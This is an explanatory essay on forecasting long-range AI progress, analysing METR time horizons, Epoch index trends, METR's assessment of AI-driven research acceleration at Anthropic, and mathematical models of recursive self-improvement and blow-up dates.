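# Can the long-range future of intelligence be projected when AI progress may be faster than exponential?

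## What would a credible long-range projection of intelligence be?

A long-range projection of intelligence is a statement about how capable minds and machines will be ten or more years from now if certain assumptions hold. People have tried to base such projections on the growth of computing power, the test scores of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, the evolution of animal brains, and the acceleration of technological and economic change over human history. Most of the interest is in the period twenty to fifty years ahead, well beyond what ordinary plans cover.

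When AI changes quickly, parents, pension funds and governments have more reason to ask about 2050, but they can learn less about it from a curve fitted to the past five years. In *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, the demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1984) observed that faster change increases the need to know the future and also makes the future harder to foresee. He added that demographers essentially know the population five years out and nobody can know the population of the twenty-second century, so arguments about forecasting are about the years between.

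AI progress can be projected with confidence only a short way ahead. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) examine the path from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human level) to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study. They think the recent pace could last at least until the end of this decade, but that today's methods could equally well reach their limits by then. They add that when growth compounds, margins of error widen so fast that the middle estimate may not help someone making a decision.

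### Projection, forecast and scenario

A projection states what follows if named assumptions hold. For example, Genewein and colleagues project that if the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls fourfold every year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost just under $1,000 in ten years. The arithmetic is sound, since ten fourfold cuts reduce the cost by a factor of about a million. The only risk is that the cost may not keep falling at that rate.

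A forecast gives the probability of an outcome. "There is a 30% chance that this job will cost less than $1,000 in 2036" is a forecast (with an invented number) because, unlike the projection, it commits its author to a probability. According to *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a projection becomes a forecast once someone brands it "most likely". The IPCC, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has good reason to care about the difference because its readers act on numbers for 2100.

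A scenario is a plausible and internally consistent account of how the future might go. For example, a scenario might describe a world in which AI costs fall for five years, then electricity runs short and governments ration it. The IPCC's *Glossary* to its synthesis report states that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts, but the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) noted that some studies call a best guess a "scenario".

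The U.S. Census Bureau's *Population Estimates and Projections* describes projections as illustrations of possible courses of change, based on assumptions about births, deaths and migration. Readers still take the middle line as a forecast. In Keyfitz's view, the statistical agency takes responsibility only for working out its assumptions, and the user is responsible for treating the result as a forecast. He also pointed out that a reader who chooses among alternative projections by which numbers he likes might as well choose among random numbers.

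### What "credible" requires

Four conditions for a credible projection seem reasonable: someone must be able to score it later, its probabilities should be calibrated, it should beat a simple baseline, and its author should be open about what it depends on.

"AI will transform society by 2050" is too vague to be a credible projection, because people in 2050 could argue indefinitely about whether it had. But making a projection more precise can also narrow what it predicts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND that language models drafted and the researchers checked, discusses the websites where people bet on or estimate when AGI will arrive. Those sites need a test that someone can verify. A narrow test is easier for an AI system to pass than the broad idea behind it,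 so the sites probably give earlier dates than surveys that use broader definitions.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance, and eight of them happen. She is well calibrated, at least on this small sample. The Brier score puts a number on her performance by taking the gap between each probability and the outcome, squaring it, and averaging:

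Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Each of the eight events that happened adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the two that didn't adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The score is the average, 0.16. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. Someone who declared all ten events certain would score 0.20, so overconfidence worsens the score even for a person who is right most of the time.

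How good 0.16 is depends on the baseline. If eight in ten events of this kind usually happen, anyone with the records could have said 80% every time and matched her. To show skill, she would have to give higher probabilities to the events that happened than to the ones that didn't. Professional forecasters don't always beat the baseline. *Accuracy of the U.S. Census Bureau National Population Projections*, a review of the Bureau's own record, found that assuming no change often did better than the assumptions its experts had worked out. For something already growing, the fair baseline is usually continued growth at the present rate. A projection that AI progress will speed up or slow down therefore has to be more accurate than one that assumes a constant rate.

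The last requirement is openness about conditions. A projection isn't strictly wrong when its assumptions fail, so it is not much use unless its author also estimates how likely they are to hold. A reader could use the $1,000 figure if told, for example, that Genewein and colleagues' fourfold yearly fall in costs had a one-in-three chance of lasting a decade. Without any such estimate, the figure is only the result of multiplying out an assumed rate.

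Long-range work can meet these conditions only in part. Nobody can score a fifty-year forecast until fifty years have passed, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. There may also be a limit to how well any method could predict the future of intelligence. The IPCC's *Glossary* for its volume on physical science notes that the predictability of some systems may be limited even with perfect models and observations. An honest, calibrated forecaster could still have to give a range too wide to answer the question.

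### The shapes that growth can take

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. In hyperexponential (or superexponential) growth, the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. An S-curve (also called a logistic or sigmoid curve) looks exponential at first, then levels off at a ceiling.

Different kinds of hyperexponential growth behave very differently in the long run. The formula for hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. A double exponential, such as a quantity that squares itself every year (2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536), also speeds up but never reaches infinity at a finite date. The table compares worked examples in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

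| Type of growth | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | unlimited |
| Double exponential | 12 months | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | unlimited |
| Hyperbolic | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 24 months |
| S-curve with a ceiling at 20 times the start | 12 months | 13 | 16 | 29 | never | does not apply |

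In the hyperbolic row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The sum 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on never exceeds 24 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. In the double exponential row, the first year has one doubling, the second two, the third four and the fourth eight. The pace becomes absurd, but the quantity is still finite on every date.

Genewein and colleagues note that only hyperbolic growth produces a mathematical singularity, although people now use "the Singularity" for any very fast take-off of AI. The usual argument for hyperbolic growth in AI rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The researchers expect friction to slow any real, finite system long before the formula reaches infinity, bending the curve into an S, but they don't claim to know where the friction would begin.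 This is hard to settle from early data. In the table, the first two doublings take 12 and 13 months on the S-curve and 12 and 12 on the exponential, and few measurements of AI are good enough to separate those.

### Two senses of intelligence, and some ways to measure them

Forecasters have to define "intelligence" before they can fit a curve to its growth. It can mean the abilities of one mind, such as how well a single person, crow or AI model reasons, remembers and learns. It can also mean the power of a whole civilisation to reach its goals, such as building a Moon rocket, which no individual has been clever enough to do alone. That power includes tools, institutions, written knowledge, energy and population size.

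The ability of the best single mind and the power of a civilisation can grow at very different rates. Human brains have not become noticeably bigger over the past twenty thousand years, while people went from stone tools to spacecraft. Genewein and colleagues argue that if running costs keep falling, today's AI abilities will become a cheap commodity and spread through the economy even if the best models stop improving. Civilisation could then become much more powerful without any improvement in the best single mind. Conversely, a far more able model might change little for years if factories, power stations or laboratory experiments limit progress.

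Definitions of advanced AI switch between the two senses. Genewein and colleagues place AGI at about the level of the median individual on most cognitive tasks. ASI, in their definition, must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology. The comparison has changed from a person to something like an entire research field, so even a correct date for AGI would not establish the date for ASI.

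The trends that people try to extend rely mostly on four measures. For animals, the common measure is relative brain size, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body weight. Without that correction, whales and elephants would rank highest, because large bodies come with large brains.

An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A 50% time horizon of five hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The model itself may finish in minutes.

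A capabilities index gives each AI model a single score, combined from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI). The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index combines tests because a single one doesn't stay useful for long. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, after which better models can't score noticeably higher. Such an index has no natural zero, so it makes no sense to say that a score has doubled, only that models gain more or fewer points per year than they used to.

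Effective compute is the computing power used, multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three factors: about 1.5 for better hardware per dollar, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Over decades, the projection depends heavily on which estimates are used. In another estimate they cite, the gain from algorithms is sixfold a year instead of threefold. This would double the yearly growth factor, making the total about a thousand times larger after ten years and a million times larger after twenty.

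Effective compute is also an input. If each equal step in ability needs ten times as much as the last, exponential growth in compute produces only linear growth in ability. If ability grows in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues consider both possible, along with anything in between.

### Whether, when and what follows

People often conflate three questions: whether something will happen, when it will happen, and what the world will be like afterwards. An answer to one can be solid while the others stay open. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, and that view doesn't specify a date. They are also sure that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, because physical law and the difficulty of some computations would limit it. This claim about the world afterwards holds whether superintelligence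 arrives in 2030 or 2130. The question of when depends most on the growth rate, and it gets most of the attention.

A forecaster who gives a date also needs to specify which stage of a technology's arrival it refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when widespread products use it; and when it begins to measurably affect work, security or politics. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

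The gaps between these stages can be long. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first installations. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must take as long. Software spreads over networks almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and sufficiently capable AI systems might help deploy themselves.

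## Is AI progress now faster than exponential?

AI models have improved faster since 2024 than before on most tests that cover both periods, but their growth is faster than exponential only if the doubling time keeps shrinking. A single drop in the doubling time of AI time horizons, say from eight months to four, would be a shift from one exponential to a steeper one.

"Acceleration" can mean a one-time switch to faster exponential growth or a growth rate that keeps rising. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows about 500-fold in three years. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows almost 4 million-fold. There is good evidence that the growth rate stepped up around 2024. The evidence that it is still rising is much weaker, and most of it comes from one company's private data.

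### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known series comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models fail more often as the tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to each model's results:

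chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^k)

Here k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is one half. If k is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours will succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. METR then plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and calculates the doubling time from the slope.

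The result depends heavily on where the data start. The table gives METR's figures from its original 2025 paper and from the January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*.

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, models since 2019 | about 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
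| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time seems to keep shrinking, but a single drop would produce the same pattern. Suppose horizons doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every three months afterwards. A trend line fitted to all the data would show the slowest growth, one fitted to data from 2023 onwards would show faster growth, and one fitted to data from 2024 onwards would show the fastest, because each later start leaves out more of the slow years.

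Comparing separate years avoids this problem. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These figures suggest a growth rate that rises each year. But few record-setting models come out each year, so one or two unusually good releases can change the estimate a lot. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's first hint of a faster pace in 2024 depended on only six data points.

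METR also changed its test. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, version 1.1 kept the same method but used a larger set of tasks. METR added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones, and its estimates of the pace of progress rose sharply. In March 2026 it corrected its statistical model, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Even a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress if horizons double every 89 days.

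A more serious problem is that METR has had the most trouble measuring the best models, which are the ones that could show whether the doubling time is still shrinking. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in spring 2026. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the existing trend, while the company's next big model, Claude Mythos Preview, seemed to be ahead of it. Todd used Mythos's score on another index to estimate a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, but METR's test couldn't confirm this because its longest task took 30 hours.

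METR has since added much longer tasks, in an update published on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes some abilities as still improving exponentially. If that summary is right, the new tasks extend the exponential trend but don't show faster-than-exponential growth.

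### The steady rise of the Epoch index

Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 15 points a year between April 2024 and the end of 2025, nearly twice the earlier rate. In September 2026 it put the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The newer estimate includes eight more months of models and should have been higher if the rate had kept climbing, but it was slightly lower.

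Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also compares a step directly with other kinds of growth. It fits eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of ability. It fits each curve to only the earlier data, checks how far the curve's predictions for the next six months miss, then adds one more data point and repeats the test. Curves that overfit the earlier data do badly on this test.

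On three of the four measures (the Epoch index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index), two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. They brought a one-off jump in scores and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. In this fit, the rate of progress rose once rather than continuously. However, Epoch AI found that several curves with continuing acceleration predicted almost as well on individual measures, so it couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

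The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies haven't trained them for. The other three measures rely mostly on programming and mathematics tasks whose answers a computer can check. Such tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The acceleration may therefore be smaller in work that is hard to check. WeirdML also has less data from before reasoning models, so a real change there could have gone unnoticed.

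If reinforcement learning caused the step, the faster pace may be temporary. A company that spends 1% of its computing budget on this kind of training can raise that spending fiftyfold without increasing the total budget. Once the share reaches 50%, further growth has to come mostly from a bigger budget. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027.

### Why the unit matters

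The Epoch index has risen in roughly a straight line since 2024, while time horizons have grown exponentially. Both can be true because a fixed gain on the index corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A rise of 15 points a year therefore corresponds to a doubling every four months, or an eightfold increase over the year.

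This follows from how researchers build such scales. In the statistical model Epoch AI used for its mathematics index, an AI system's chance of answering a question depends on its ability minus the question's difficulty. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. On a typical question, a system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. That chance rises to 73% with one more unit of ability and 88% with two. When equal steps on a scale stand for equal multiplications, exponential growth appears as a straight line.

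Whether growth is exponential therefore depends on the unit used to measure it. Epoch AI converted time horizons to logarithms before fitting an exponential curve to them, so it was testing for double exponential growth in hours. Any steadily rising series can look linear, exponential or hyperbolic on a suitable scale. The claim that AI progress is hyperexponential has no definite meaning until the speaker names the unit and explains why it matters.

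Hours of human work may not be an evenly spaced measure of AI ability, though they are an appealing unit because employers pay for them. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

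Fithian's result could mean that AI ability has recently sped up more than the doubling times suggest. In METR's January table, the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. Much of that growth was in the range where each doubling requires a smaller gain in ability. Doublings since then have probably required larger gains.

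### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR published its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, forecasts for future models, and employee survey results. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

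METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement behind this is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the previous two.

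The confidence interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. METR concluded that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without it Anthropic would now be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9 times.

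The company's employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal answers as very weak evidence, and pointed out that faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. If half the time it takes to build a better model goes on training runs and experiments that AI cannot shorten, doing the other half 12 times as fast would make the whole process only about 1.8 times as fast. METR also learned that AI was mainly assisting human researchers, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

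Unreleased models had a large effect on the result. METR's data included three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the technical documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR said its figure was higher because it had added newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

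The 1.9 figure compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it, so it doesn't show whether the rate kept rising during the year. Anthropic's published estimates did rise as it released more models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the documentation for Opus 5.5, in September, gave at least 1.5, and the later estimates were 1.7 and 1.9. Either a continuing rise or a single step later than October 2025 would produce that sequence. With a single step, each new model would add more data from after the step and so raise the later average.

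The scores could reflect a one-time jump, a lasting increase in pace, or both. thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after, but argues that the internal models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well. On this reading, a larger model gave Anthropic a large one-time gain, and the lasting increase in pace is smaller than METR's headline figure.

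METR's list of limitations, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, includes signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months. METR also found no major bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. A lack of bottlenecks would allow AI to keep speeding up its own development, but doesn't show that it will.

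### The missing evidence

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR thinks is ideal.

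Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also promised a report with Anthropic's analysis.

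That is a reasonable argument for keeping research methods secret, but it doesn't make the public evidence any stronger. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra, who called for far more and better evidence. The magazine also reports doubts about METR's independence, because METR needs the companies' cooperation to do its work. NDTV reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, although they give it access to their models.

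### Catching up and spending more

Anthropic's acceleration may partly reflect a slow start. Naam argues that much of the improvement in its public models came from catching up with the leaders, and METR listed an unusually low growth rate in 2023–2025 as a reason its figure could be too high. A company that adopts its rivals' methods can improve faster than the field. This would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies, and why the Epoch index rose steadily through the same year. Timing may also explain the index's steady rise, because it tracks released models, while METR's most striking data came from unreleased ones.

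Progress can appear to accelerate when a faster-improving company overtakes the leader, even if both improve at a steady pace. Suppose one company starts at a score of 100 and gains 10 points a year, while another starts at 90 and gains 20 points a year. They tie at 110 after one year, and then the second company leads. The best score in the field therefore rises by 10 points in the first year and by 20 points a year after that.

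Higher spending is another possible cause. In an analysis that Naam summarises, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI. Their finding could be consistent with METR's conclusion that training compute did not grow faster, because a company's inputs also include staff, data and the computing power it uses for experiments. The two analyses could still disagree about the 80%, though METR listed causes other than AI among the reasons it might be overestimating.

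Whether the rate of progress keeps rising depends partly on what caused the acceleration. If more spending caused it, progress will speed up further only while spending grows faster and faster, and investors will eventually reach a limit. If AI caused it, recursive self-improvement could turn a one-time increase in the rate into hyperexponential growth.

### Slower progress on everyday research

Benchmarks may also exaggerate how fast AI is improving at real work. Naam bases this criticism on figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 about how often their AI models succeed at tasks inside the companies. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the models can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates from index scores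 imply about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as Naam's figures.

Part of this gap arises because METR's times come from skilled programmers who are new to a task, and someone who knows the project well may finish it up to 10 times faster. Converting index scores into hours is also unreliable. Todd's estimate for Mythos was about six hours at 80% success, while the METR chart that Naam reproduces shows about four.

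If real horizons were always one thirty-third of benchmark horizons, both would grow at the same rate. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth soon makes up for a constant gap, since even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. More importantly, he claims the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, he finds, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend and fell further behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development.

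If that holds up, there may be no acceleration in the kind of work that matters most for recursive self-improvement. But four months is only about one doubling at METR's recent pace. The tasks may also have changed. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they probably choose harder ones as the models improve. The success rate could then stay flat while the models got better. It could also rise without the models getting better, if researchers learn to avoid the requests that fail.

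METR's November update gives Naam some support. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a good experiment is more like these tasks than like fixing a program that either runs or doesn't. But results from a single date can't show how fast the models' judgment is improving, and few earlier measurements exist for comparison.

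### What the data can distinguish

The data are now good enough to reject a constant rate of AI improvement since 2023, at least in programming and mathematics. They also count against a single jump in capability at Mythos with no change in pace. They don't yet show whether the rate rose once and stayed higher or is still rising, even at Anthropic, where the evidence for acceleration is strongest.

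A rough calculation suggests that it would be hard to tell a one-time jump in the rate of progress from continuing acceleration using a year of scores. According to dprkay, Anthropic's scores on METR's graph have been rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, which implies about 15 points a year before then. If the rate jumped from 15 to 29 and stayed there, the score would be 29 points higher by October 2026. It would rise by the same amount if the rate climbed evenly from 15 to 43 over the year, and the two paths would never be more than 3.5 points apart during that time. For comparison, dprkay finds gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between models that appear to be versions of the same one.

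If both paths continued, they would be about 10 points apart by April 2027 and 28 points apart by October 2027, too much to attribute to noise. Another year of scores could settle the question for Anthropic on this index, if the company shares them with outsiders.

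## What does faster-than-exponential growth do to a forecast?

If each doubling takes less time than the last, the distant part of a forecast depends on how quickly the doubling time shrinks, and nobody can estimate that reliably from a few years of data. Suppose a measure of AI ability first doubles in four months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6, 3.24 and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 4 ÷ 0.10 = 40 months. The total is 80 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, and 200 months if each is 2% shorter. If the doubling time stays at four months, no finite period can hold infinitely many doublings.

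| Each doubling is shorter by | Time for four doublings | Growth after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.0 months | 8-fold | 512-fold | 1 billion-fold | unlimited |
| 2% | 15.5 months | 8.4-fold | 900-fold | 45 trillion-fold | 200 months |
| 5% | 14.8 months | 9-fold | 3,200-fold | past infinity | 80 months |
| 10% | 13.8 months | 10-fold | 3.8 million-fold | past infinity | 40 months |

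After four doublings, noisy data can hardly separate these cases. The gap between no shortening and 2% shortening is only half a month, while METR's correction of up to 20% in March 2026 amounts to about 1.3 months of progress at this pace. Yet only the case with 2% shortening reaches infinity, which it does in under 17 years.

More data would help, but it might come late. Ten doublings take 40, 37, 32 and 26 months in the four cases, so an analyst could probably tell the extremes apart by then. But ability would already have grown a thousandfold, and in the 10% case the formula reaches infinity only 14 months later.

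### The equation and its blow-up date

The continuous version of this kind of growth is

dx/dt = g·x^(1+e)

where x is the quantity, with x = 1 at the start, and g is its growth rate at that moment. The number e measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If e is zero, the growth rate stays at g and growth is exponential. If e is positive, the growth rate is g·x^e, which rises as x does. Dividing both sides by x^(1+e) and integrating from the start gives

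x(t) = (1 − e·g·t)^(−1/e)

The bracket shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at t = 1/(e·g), the blow-up date, when x becomes infinite. Each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before, so if each doubling is 10%, 5% or 2% shorter than the last, e is about 0.15, 0.07 or 0.03.

Small errors in e matter so much because the wait until blow-up is inversely proportional to e. If x starts out growing at a rate that would double it every four months, g is about 2.08 per year. With a January 2027 start, an estimate of 0.03 for e puts the blow-up in 2043, but the date is 2036 if the true value is 0.05 and 2075 if it is 0.01. If an analyst gives any probability to e being zero or negative, the average blow-up date is infinite, whatever the median is.

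Measuring progress differently changes e but not the blow-up date. Tracking x² instead of x halves e and doubles g, so 1/(e·g) stays the same. This makes the date seem more reliable than the growth rate, which depends on the measure. But no real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must stop describing the world by that date. Human population followed a similar curve for centuries and then departed from it.

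### What would set the exponent

In AI, e would depend on two opposing effects: better AI does more research, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine this balance in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research while the stock of computer chips stayed fixed.

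In their toy model, the chips at first run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Each further doubling takes more papers. If the number triples each time, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that, and growth keeps slowing. If the number rises by only half each time, two researchers need a month and a half to write the next three papers. Every doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many fit into eight months.

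The break-even point comes when each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last. Eth and Davidson express this as the return to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If S is the quality of the software and R is the total research, then

S = R^r

On fixed hardware, software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month, so dR/dt = c·S for some constant c. Combining the two gives

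dS/dt = r·c·S^(2 − 1/r)

This is the hyperbolic equation again, with e = 1 − 1/r. The growth rate rises only if r is greater than one. If r is exactly one, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is below one, the growth rate falls.

Software would keep improving even if r were below one. Forethought considers a case in which AI takes over all the research when software is doubling every month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

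In the opening example, doubling times that shorten by 10%, 5% and 2% correspond to r of about 1.18, 1.08 and 1.03. A forecaster would therefore have to know r to within a few hundredths to say whether the blow-up date is three years away or 17.

### How well anyone knows the return to research

The estimates are much less precise than that. Eth and Davidson compare how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. For image recognition, they use an Epoch AI analysis that gives an r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, the median improvement on large problems was 28% a year while the supply of programmers grew by about 7%, which suggests an r of 4, though Eth and Davidson put little trust in that figure.

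They settle on a range of roughly 1 to 4, partly because these measures miss new abilities and improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had increasing computing power for their experiments, which may explain some of the improvement in software.

The range of best guesses for r includes both 0.5 and 2. With an r of 0.5, e is −1 and software improves by the same amount every month. With an r of 2, the formula reaches infinity in less than 14 months if the first doubling takes four.

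AI does only part of the research today, so Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a more general condition. Progress in algorithms speeds up by itself, with no growth in human staff or computing power, if

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of AI ability) × (extra ability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

where each factor compares percentage changes. The return to research is Eth and Davidson's r. When AI does everything and software that is twice as good does twice the research, the other two factors multiply to one and the condition reduces to r > 1.

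Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last factor at 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle factor then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the Epoch index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

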